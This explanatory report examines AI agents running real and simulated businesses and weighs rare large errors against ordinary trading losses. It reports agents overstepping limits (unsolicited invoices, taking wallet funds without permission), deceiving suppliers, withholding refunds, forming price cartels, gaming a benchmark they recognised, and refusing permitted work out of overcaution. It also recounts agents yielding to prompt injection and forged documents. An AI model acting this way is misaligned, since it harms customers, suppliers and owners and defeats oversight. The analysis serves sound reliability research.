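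During the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius held a vote to name the AI agent that would be its chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Someone else claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organization had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. According to Anthropic, the people overseeing the trial had to take back control. The episode cost nothing directly, but anyone the agent accepts as its boss can make requests that would lose the business much more money than a discount.

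Reporters at the Wall Street Journal took this approach further. In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in the newspaper's office, run by a version of Claudius with a starting balance of $1,000. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes two versions of the agent. The first used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the reporter Joanna Stern had to approve its purchases. The second used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported to an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, and could place orders of up to $80 each without approval.

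The first version refused unsuitable requests while only a few colleagues were using it, but it became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and sent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a two-hour event during which everything would be free. Another reporter later cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, and it dropped all prices to zero.

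Around the same time, the agent agreed to buy a live fish, several bottles of wine and a PlayStation 5, which colleagues had described as "marketing". All of these arrived, and the agent gave them away. Stern had to approve purchases at this stage, so she presumably allowed these. She was there to see what would happen, and an owner spending their own money would probably have refused. The agent needed her approval only for purchases, so it could cut every price to zero without asking anyone.

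According to the Journal's report, the agent was "more than $1,000 in the red" at this point, but the headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference. Even the lower figure is a large part of the $1,000 the agent started with, and the article describes the business as bankrupt.

The second version held out for a while. Then Long posted a forged document about the company's legal purpose and fake minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated and that this seemed to be an attempted fraud. Seymour replied that nobody should act on them without confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the forged decisions anyway, and all items became free again.

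This second failure is more worrying than the first because both agents identified the right response but did not stick to it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context (the text the model can take into account at once) filled up. Anthropic also said that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude it offers to users. Andon Labs ended the experiment after three weeks by switching the agent off.

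The largest fraud of this type involved a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on X. Bankrbot, an automated payment service, carried out cryptocurrency transfers when it found instructions in public posts. In May 2026 a user reportedly sent the wallet a digital membership token that expanded what it was allowed to do. The user then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message, which was an instruction to Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB, another memecoin, to a particular wallet. Grok posted the translation, and Bankrbot made the transfer. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in text a model has to process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) values the coins at about $200,000.

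No one stopped the payment, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) values the coins at $155,000 to $200,000. It quotes a Bankr developer who said that 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave about $31,000 to $40,000 unrecovered. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers left the block out when they rewrote the software.

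Neither Grok nor Bankrbot was running a business, so we can learn little from the case about commercial judgement. It is still relevant to an agent that reads customer emails and can pay invoices, because the attacker only needed one program to treat another program's text as an order, and didn't need the wallet's password.

### Fraud committed

Errors can also harm people who never chose to deal with the agent. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment with seven agents, each running on a different company's leading model. Each agent had a computer, a bank account containing $300, an email address and an account with Stripe, a payment service that can issue invoices. The agents were instructed to make as much money as they could, and they had 72 hours.

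An agent nicknamed Quinn, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, set up a service that checked public software projects for problems. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners and offered a paid version. When it reached the limit on its email account, it subscribed to a paid mailing service and sent another 113 messages before that service temporarily blocked it as well. It then noticed that Stripe emails invoices directly to customers, and that those emails didn't count towards its limits.

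Quinn sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350, about 41 times its starting capital, to people who had not ordered anything. Each invoice was for between $49 and $599. In its reasoning log, Quinn considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales step, because the recipients had already received a free audit. People at Bottleneck Labs noticed when recipients complained about spam, and they halted the run and voided the invoices.

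A second agent, running on Grok 4.5, also found that it could get around its email limit by sending invoices, and it sent unsolicited ones totaling $81. Together the two agents billed strangers for $12,431, the figure in Bottleneck Labs' headline. The Grok agent had earlier collected job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and emailed them about a résumé-writing service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day.

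Quinn's invoices asked for payment for work that Quinn had not done and nobody had ordered, and some recipients might have paid by mistake. A human salesperson who did this would be in serious trouble. It is debatable whether the invoices were legally fraud, since the log reads more like a bad rationalization than a plan to deceive, and a recipient who read the invoice carefully could have ignored it.

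The invoices didn't cost the operator $12,350 either. No outside customer paid any of the seven agents anything, so there was nothing to refund. If customers had paid, the business would have looked very profitable for a few weeks, until they disputed the charges. This error is harder to catch than a giveaway because an operator who watched only the bank balance would have seen money coming in.

The experiment's confirmed costs were more ordinary. The seven agents together spent about $360 of their $2,100 in capital on real transactions. Running the models for three days cost around $2,800, or $400 per agent, which was more than each agent had been given as capital.

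Quinn's $300 also didn't limit how much it could demand, because sending an invoice costs almost nothing. An agent that bills people, emails them or makes claims about them can create liabilities while spending very little. The earlier arithmetic left out these liabilities because it assumed that an agent's losses come from spending or promising money.

In a smaller case, an agent took something instead of demanding it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed coins to pay fees on a test network, and when it failed to get free ones, it used a wallet that already contained some, without permission. The coins had little real-world value and the model was not running a business, but the same behaviour with a customer's wallet would be theft.

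### Bad contracts

The Happy Hour agent also made what may be the worst contract in these trials. A customer who found nothing he wanted in stock asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom the report calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben asked it to redo the arithmetic, and it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

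Moments later the agent let Ben use $1,000 of the new credit to pay for the purchase. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, about three and a half times the total sales of all seven machines. In a later message to the company, the agent still described Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. Ben only held the agent to the price it had offered, and didn't have to lie.

The shop would have spent less than $49,000 to honour the remaining credit, because credit is redeemed for goods at the shop's prices. If goods cost the shop half of what it charged, it would have spent about $24,500, which would still have ruined a shop with $1,001. The credit presumably lapsed when the agent cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

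The onion contract in Project Vend's second phase was much smaller. A product engineer asked Claudius to agree on a price for onions to be delivered in January. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in that trial too, responded enthusiastically and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the market price in January was higher, and the customer would pay the shop if it was lower.

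At this size, the shop could have afforded to be wrong about the price of onions, since it would have owed $260 if the price had doubled. But the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, prohibits contracts of this kind. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee, who happened to know about the law, told the agents. Their ignorance is forgivable, because many human shopkeepers have probably never heard of the law either. An operator would worry more that Seymour had already suggested using the same arrangement for other bulk goods before anyone had checked whether it was legal.

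Seymour was supposed to catch Claudius's mistakes, but the two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. In this case Seymour turned a customer's suggestion into a detailed contract.

The wage offer followed a report of shoplifting. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts $10 an hour to act as a security officer. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down, adding that Seymour would have had to approve the hire anyway. Paying that rate for a few hours would have saved the shop very little and exposed it to a claim for unpaid wages.

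In both cases, a colleague happened to be reading the chat and intervened. That was luck, unlike the approval step that blocked the $5 MacBooks.

### Promised losses and completed losses

The table lists the largest cases with a dollar figure, in order of the amount at stake.

| Case | Type | Amount at stake | Compared with capital | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Hour orders | Giveaway | About $493,000 | About 490 times the balance | Agent cancelled them after contacting Andon Labs |
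| Lobstar Wilde transfer | Giveaway | $441,000 at market price | Almost 9 times the original funding | Completed; recipient got about $40,000 |
| Grok-linked wallet | Fraud suffered | $155,000 to $200,000 | No business involved | Completed; 80% reportedly returned |
| Happy Hour credit | Bad contract | $49,000 | About 49 times the balance | Presumably lapsed with the orders |
| Quinn's invoices | Fraud committed | $12,350 | About 41 times the capital | People voided them; nobody had paid |
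| Wall Street Journal stock | Mostly fraud suffered | Hundreds of dollars to just over $1,000 | Up to all of the starting balance | Mostly completed; PlayStation returned |

If we count only money actually lost, the ranking changes a lot. The two wallet cases come first, at very roughly $30,000 to $40,000 each if we value Lobstar Wilde's coins at what the recipient got for them. The Journal's vending machine is third, with a much smaller loss. The Happy Hour orders and the invoices drop to about zero.

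I̶t would be a mistake to read this as evidence that shopkeeping agents are safer than agents with wallets.

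## Do AI-run businesses lose money through rare errors or ordinary trading?

Most of the losses at AI-run shops came from ordinary trading. The shops had few customers, wasted stock in small amounts, and owed more for rent, staff and advertising than their sales brought in. People stopped the largest errors before they cost much money.

To see how much rare errors matter, we can split a business's losses into tail losses, repeated small errors and poor trading. Repeated small errors, such as ordering too much bread every week, cost little each time but add up. Poor trading means too few customers or fixed costs that are too high. (Fixed costs, such as rent, are those a business owes however little it sells.)

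### Andon Café

Mona's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026. In about two months under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, a loss of $6,000. These are Andon Labs' own figures, from a post that the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) quotes in its notes on a talk by Lukas Petersson.

The $6,000 leaves out fixed costs, which were much larger. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a screen on the café's wall in June. It showed that 18,486 kronor remained of an initial 300,000 (about $28,000), so Mona had lost about $26,000 since mid-March. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but together they suggest that around $20,000 went on things other than supplies, presumably rent, wages, equipment and the one-time costs of opening. (Reports in May gave the budget as $21,000, so Andon Labs may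 have added money later, or the two figures may count different things.)

Better purchasing would have reduced the café's loss but not eliminated it. If ingredients normally cost a third of a café's sales, a manager who ordered perfectly would have spent $3,000 to make the $9,000 of sales. Sales would then have exceeded purchases by $6,000 instead of falling $6,000 short. With that $12,000 improvement, the café would still have lost about $14,000. It is unfair to blame the agent for all of that loss, since few cafés recover their opening costs in two months.

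The purchasing errors were small and frequent. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison noted that the baristas also started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases.

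Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that many of these errors happened because Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fit in the text the model could process at once. If she is right, a better memory would have saved money every week, while cancelling the single worst order would have changed the accounts very little. Andon Labs also called Gemini "easy to fool", so persuasion probably explains some of the loss.

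A few of Mona's actions could have become expensive. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that in the first two weeks it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. It later booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. A regulator could have withdrawn a permit, or the event's organiser could have demanded compensation. Neither seems to have happened, and Fortune (2026) reported that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

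The lack of customers became a bigger problem over time. The café sold 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, and PYMNTS wrote in a headline that business "boomed". But those two weeks made up more than half of everything the café sold under Gemini, so daily sales in the following weeks were less than half their initial level. Curiosity probably brought in many of the first customers.

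Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AI Engineer's notes say trading results improved modestly, though the new model also started with suppliers and staff already in place. On the day Nextgov/FCW visited, the café had too little stock, the opposite of its earlier problem. Most of the menu was unavailable, and Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns. Ordering less reduces waste but also leaves less to sell. The barista said Mona now checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not bought a bun.

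The café lost 715 kronor that morning. At 715 kronor a day, its remaining money would have lasted less than four weeks. It was still open in November, so Andon Labs had presumably put in more money, but Tuutti reported that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. Nine customers spending $8 each would bring in $72, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full day, let alone cover the coffee, the rent and the model.

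So the café would have lost money even without its worst error. But its steady losses made it more vulnerable to a large one. A $1,700 fraud would have taken about 6% of its capital when it opened, and nearly all of what was left by June.

### Andon Market

The San Francisco shop had a larger budget, $100,000, and a longer commitment, a three-year lease. The budget would cover a loss of about $2,800 a month over the lease. Soon after the shop opened in April, Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders of Andon Labs thought this unlikely. It also mentions scheduling problems and large unnecessary orders.

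Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that Luna had spent about $13,000 running the shop by the end of that month. Early sales were only about $2,000. Some of the spending was on stock the shop could still sell, so the difference overstates the loss.

Wages alone make the shop hard to run at a profit. Luna hired two full-time workers, who would cost about $6,900 a month before payroll taxes if they earn $20 an hour. A shop that makes $8 on each candle would have to sell about 29 candles every day to cover their wages, and more to cover the rent. It is unclear how much of the payroll Andon Labs charges to Luna's budget, but a commercial owner would have to pay all of it.

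Luna's three months ended in July. In September, Slashdot summarised an SFGate reporter's visit under a headline that described the shop as having no customers and "losing money fast". The reporter also found revenue far below the cost of running the model, which is stronger evidence of losses than an empty shop on what may have been a quiet day. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reported losses, along with contented employees.

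Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Petersson, has said that Luna can do a shopkeeper's individual tasks, such as buying stock and setting reasonable prices, but may lack something more strategic. That seems plausible, since the shop's early stock was mostly candles, granola bars, honey and a random selection of books, and it didn't take fraud for the shop to do badly.

It is harder to say how much the agent was to blame for either shop's losses. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first year under human managers, and Andon Labs did not give a person the same premises and budget for comparison. An experienced human manager might have lost less or refused the lease.

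### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs' newest trial, Make Me a Million-Bench, removed the rent and the shop staff. Its results were published in December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 in capital per business. The agents worked on Andon Labs' Pion and could start other agents to help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

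The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages to potential customers. The businesses had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. They launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

All 15 lost money. They made 12 sales between them, worth $825.91, and lost a total of $2,742. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result for each business, so we can calculate how much of each model's loss came from its worst one:

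| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss | Worst business | Worst as share of total | Average loss of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 | $254 | 57% | $48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 | $503 | 50% | $128 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 | $311 | 24% | $243 |

If we remove each model's worst business, the other four still lost money, and the ranking stays the same. This is true even for Astra and Fable, where one business in five caused at least half the damage, which could suggest tail losses.

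The worst business also doesn't seem to have failed through one error. Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue in the trial, $338 from two sales, but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Faisal attributes Fable's losses to heavy advertising, which an agent buys a few clicks at a time. An owner could have stopped the advertising on the first or second day, without having to catch any single large error.

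A share of 50% or 57% is also unremarkable when there are only five businesses. Suppose the sizes of the losses follow an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. The largest of five losses then makes up this share of the total on average:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 46%

It makes up at least half the total in nearly a third of such groups, and at least 57% in about a sixth. Astra's share is high partly because its other businesses did so little. Astra's worst loss, $254, was smaller than four of Neon's five losses.

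The trial was too short to reveal much about rare errors. The 15 businesses each ran for 77 hours, or about 48 days of trading in total. If a business makes a ruinous error once a year on average, there was only about a 12% chance that any of the 15 would make one during the trial. The $1,000 of capital also limited what each agent could spend. The results would not include losses from customers who dispute a charge weeks later or sue over a broken promise.

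Three days is also a short time for judging ordinary trading. A new website needs time to appear in search results and win repeat customers, and several of the businesses depended on Christmas. But the published losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

### Why the least active model ranked first

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, which accounts for almost three-quarters of its loss. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times although the trial didn't allow any. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as explaining that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

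An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15 businesses, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at running a business. Revenue per dollar spent is a better guide, though still rough with so few sales. If we assume each loss is spending minus revenue, Fable spent about $1,700 and got back 41 cents per dollar, Neon spent about $1,400 and got back 9 cents per dollar, and Astra got back nothing.

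Agents other than Astra have also been inactive. In the 72-hour trial by Bottleneck Labs, which also produced no revenue, almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. One, running on the model Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. An owner loses little cash when an agent is inactive, but still pays rent on any premises and gets no business in return.

More activity doesn't guarantee customers either. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent named Saul had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. Saul made 1,129 tool calls (actions such as running a command or opening a page) and some legitimate improvements to the app. It spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue. The headline loss is $447, but Saul's bank and card balance fell by only about $100,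 from $350 to $250.50. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

Finding customers seems to be the skill that simulations test least. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, the software supplies the customers, and an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, finished a simulated year with an average of about $15,500.

Fable came closer to a working business. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads, and Fable made 11 of them. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and raised Fable's revenue from $698 to about $1,640. Its total loss would have shrunk from $1,013 to about $70, or $14 per business.

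This estimate is generous, because it assumes that extra orders cost nothing to fill and that people shop for funeral programmes as they do for everything else, and it leaves out the cost of running the model. Even so, it suggests that a fairly ordinary weakness in selling explains most of Fable's loss. Andon Labs concluded that current models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

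### When rare losses become the limit

Eliminating rare large losses would change these businesses' results very little. Their owners would gain more by finding more customers, moving somewhere cheaper, or using a cheaper model.

The agents running the café, the San Francisco shop and all 15 online businesses don't yet perform well enough on average. This weakens one argument against unsupervised operation, that agents already trade well and only rare disasters hold them back.

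The natural reply is that rare losses become the limit as soon as ordinary trading turns profitable. In the invented shop from earlier, a $3,000 error once in 12,000 decisions costs an average of 25 cents per decision. As the agent gets better at trading, the margin on an ordinary decision rises:

- Below zero, the shop loses money even if the agent makes no large errors.
- Between zero and 25 cents, ordinary trading is profitable but the rare error turns the average into a loss. Here, reliability decides whether the business is viable.
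- Above 25 cents, the shop makes a profit on average, though an early error can still ruin it if it has little capital.

A shop needs the highest reliability just after ordinary trading turns profitable, when its margin is still small. At a margin of 5 cents per decision, it can afford only one $3,000 error in 60,000 decisions, compared with one in 6,000 at the original 50 cents.

 

The reply is right about thin margins, but some businesses may pass through the middle stage quickly. Fable's permit reports for builders brought in $316, apparently from four sales at $79 each. If a future agent kept $40 of each sale after advertising, 75 sales would cover a $3,000 error. A café that keeps a dollar or two on each coffee would need to sell 1,500 to 3,000 coffees to cover the same error.

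Fable's businesses also show that rare errors could soon start to matter. With a typical human conversion rate, the five together would have been within about $70 of breaking even, before the cost of running the model. At that point, a single mistake costing a few hundred dollars would be larger than the net result of all their other trading. Anthropic's office shop may have reached this stage in its later phase, when loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

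An agent that earns more usually also takes on more risk. It has to accept terms of service, take orders, promise delivery dates and pay suppliers, and each of these can go wrong. Astra avoided many such risks by doing very little. Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Neon's false statements had no reported cost in three days with one sale, but a business with thousands of customers could owe refunds or compensation to many more people.

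## Has the worst case improved along with the average?

Agents' average results have improved a lot since 2025, and so have their ordinary bad results. Leading models no longer go bankrupt in the best-known shop simulation, and recent models break rules less often in simulated customer service. We know much less about the rare errors that matter most to an unsupervised business. The published tests are too short to measure how often an agent makes an error that occurs once in thousands of decisions, and the most detailed study of reliability doesn't cover people who deliberately try to cause such errors.

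### Fewer losing weeks in Project Vend

The main real-world evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's office shops. The first shop lost money in 2025. For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin across all the machines combined largely disappeared.

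Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools first, which raised prices and lengthened waits. The inventory system also now showed what each item had cost, and payment links let Claudius collect money before it ordered anything. These changes target the kind of error that hurt the first shop most, which was selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

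The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

The trend is better evidence about ordinary weeks than about the worst case, because a person still checked every purchase and combined accounts can hide a bad week in London behind a good one in San Francisco. Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, since Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

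The agent had nearly stopped having loss-making weeks among colleagues who had tired of testing it. With fresher testers at The Wall Street Journal, much the same agent gave away its stock within three weeks, after a reporter fooled Seymour with forged board papers.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs was more optimistic in June 2026. He said at a Fortune conference, Lichtenberg reports, that after six months Anthropic's machine was doing so well that it "started to become a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted people could do much better. He also said that agents do best in simple operations, and that cafés and shops are messier.

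Before the conference where he spoke, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break one of the company's agents, Vendo. One of them used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead authorising a request, and Vendo rejected it. A similar trick had worked on Seymour about half a year earlier, which suggests the worst case has improved, but a single forgery is weak evidence. Vendo did worse under a heavy load, when it recorded purchases in its notes that it hadn't made. Such an error could be expensive if it concerned a supplier's invoice.

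### Vending-Bench and its bad runs

Real shops produce results slowly, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation. In the first version, Vending-Bench (2025), capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that derailed. IntuitionLabs reports that leading models at the time, including Grok 4, still earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with a human baseline of $844.

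Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, emails them orders, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses this payment more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

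Andon Labs used what it had learned from real machines to make the second version harsher. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the deal after the agent agrees to it. Honest suppliers can deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agents also got better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

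Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. The record has risen by about $820 a month on average.

To judge the worst case, we need to know how much the runs differed. In September, Andon Labs listed these averages with a ± figure for each of the top ten models. The last column is calculated from those figures.

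| Model | Average balance | ± | Worst of five runs was at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $11,219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $2,806 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $6,213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $4,267 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $2,631 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | $3,978 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | $5,016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | $2,550 |
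| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | $2,140 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | $5,851 |

The calculation assumes that the ± is a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number. If it is the standard deviation itself, the worst runs were better than the table suggests. For a given average and standard error, the lowest possible result occurs when four of the five runs are equal and the fifth is four standard errors below the average. For Astra, that gives $15,515 − 4 × $1,074 = $11,219.

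All fifty of these runs ended with more than $2,100, over four times the $500 they started with. The worst case has improved since Grok 4.3, an older model whose runs ended with an average balance of $35. If none of those runs ended in debt, every one of them lost most of its starting capital.

The leaderboard can also rank models by their geometric mean, which a single bad run lowers much more than it lowers the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. If four runs end at $12,000 and one at $100, the arithmetic mean is $9,620, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the geometric mean is only about $4,600. The gap is smaller for the leading models. Given the spreads above, it can be at most about $175 for Astra and $1,450 for Opus 5.

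### What five runs can reveal

Five runs are enough to expose a model that often collapses, but not one that does so occasionally. If a model goes bankrupt in a fraction q of simulated years, the chance that five independent runs all avoid it is (1 − q)^5:

| Bankruptcies per simulated year | Chance of five runs without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |

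An owner would probably not hand a shop to a manager with a 10% chance of bankrupting it each year, but such a manager would pass this test more often than not.

Pooling the fifty runs gives somewhat stronger evidence. If each of the ten models went bankrupt in one year out of 20, the chance of seeing no bankruptcies in fifty runs would be only about 8%. But these ten models were the best of 63, and a bankruptcy would have lowered a model's average by about a fifth, perhaps enough to drop it from the list. The sample therefore leaves out some of the bankruptcies we want to count.

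A business can also suffer a large loss without going bankrupt. Suppose Astra had prepaid $3,000 to a fake supplier late in one of its five one-year runs. Its average would have dropped by $600, well within the margin of ±$1,074, and that run would still have ended with a large profit. The same loss in the first months would have bankrupted the business. To find such errors, someone would have to read the transactions and list the largest loss in each run.

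Newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, about $1,950 less than Opus 5. The difference could easily be chance, given how much Opus 5's results varied, but an operator would still want to test a new model before switching to it.

Fable 5.2's low score raises a different problem, because the model recognised the test. According to 新智元, it remembered that the benchmark's paper gave each product a reference price and a base level of sales. It assumed that supplier bankruptcies were traps and customer complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of its low score.

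Caution like this lowers the average and may well improve the worst run, so a ranking by average could favour a riskier agent. The same model may behave differently in a real shop, where it has less reason to suspect a trap. In Andon Labs' live trial of online businesses, Fable spent heavily on advertising, which does not suggest caution.

The human comparison is also much less settled than Petersson's remark implies. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year of Vending-Bench 2, nearly four times the best model's balance. The human baseline in the original test was $844. The tests differ, and the first figure is an estimate of good play while the second is a recorded result. Still, the first is about 75 times the second, so "better than a human" means little unless we know which human. Neither figure shows how often a human manager would go bankrupt,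 which an owner would need to know to compare worst cases.

### What the bank balance leaves out

The simulation's prompt tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts. An agent can therefore improve its score in ways that would create serious liabilities for a real business, and some of the newest models do.

GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second only to Astra among the models tested by late September. It was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests and wrote in its notes a policy of not telling suppliers about duplicate shipments.

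Claude Opus 5.5 lied about prices. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The competitor matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these cases are probably not memory lapses.

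In the simulation, such a lie simply saves 35 cents per can. A real supplier who discovered it might cancel the account. Customers who don't get their refunds can dispute the card payment, and a payment company that sees many disputes may stop serving the shop. These costs arrive late and all at once, as tail losses tend to, and the simulation's one-year balance doesn't include them.

Higher scores haven't always come with worse behaviour. Astra earned more than GPT-6 Sol, and Andon Labs never caught Astra lying. In a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, so this improvement could be worth more to an owner than the $1,950 difference in average profit.

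### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From the first, GAIA, they used 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

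Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The study turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where the developer allowed it. In further runs, it reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Another language model then read the records and looked for rules the agent had broken.

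This produced twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated attempts; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Success despite tool failures; despite changed data formats; despite reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher for successes than for failures; a Brier score that combines the two |
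| Safety | Share of attempts with no broken rule; severity of the violations that occur |

Outcome consistency is a reliability measure that can differ from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, close to the minimum of 0. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The study averages these scores over all tasks.

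Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. An agent that succeeds on four out of five attempts at every task has a consistency of 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. An operator could learn which tasks to keep away from the second agent, but not from the first, because it sometimes fails at every task.

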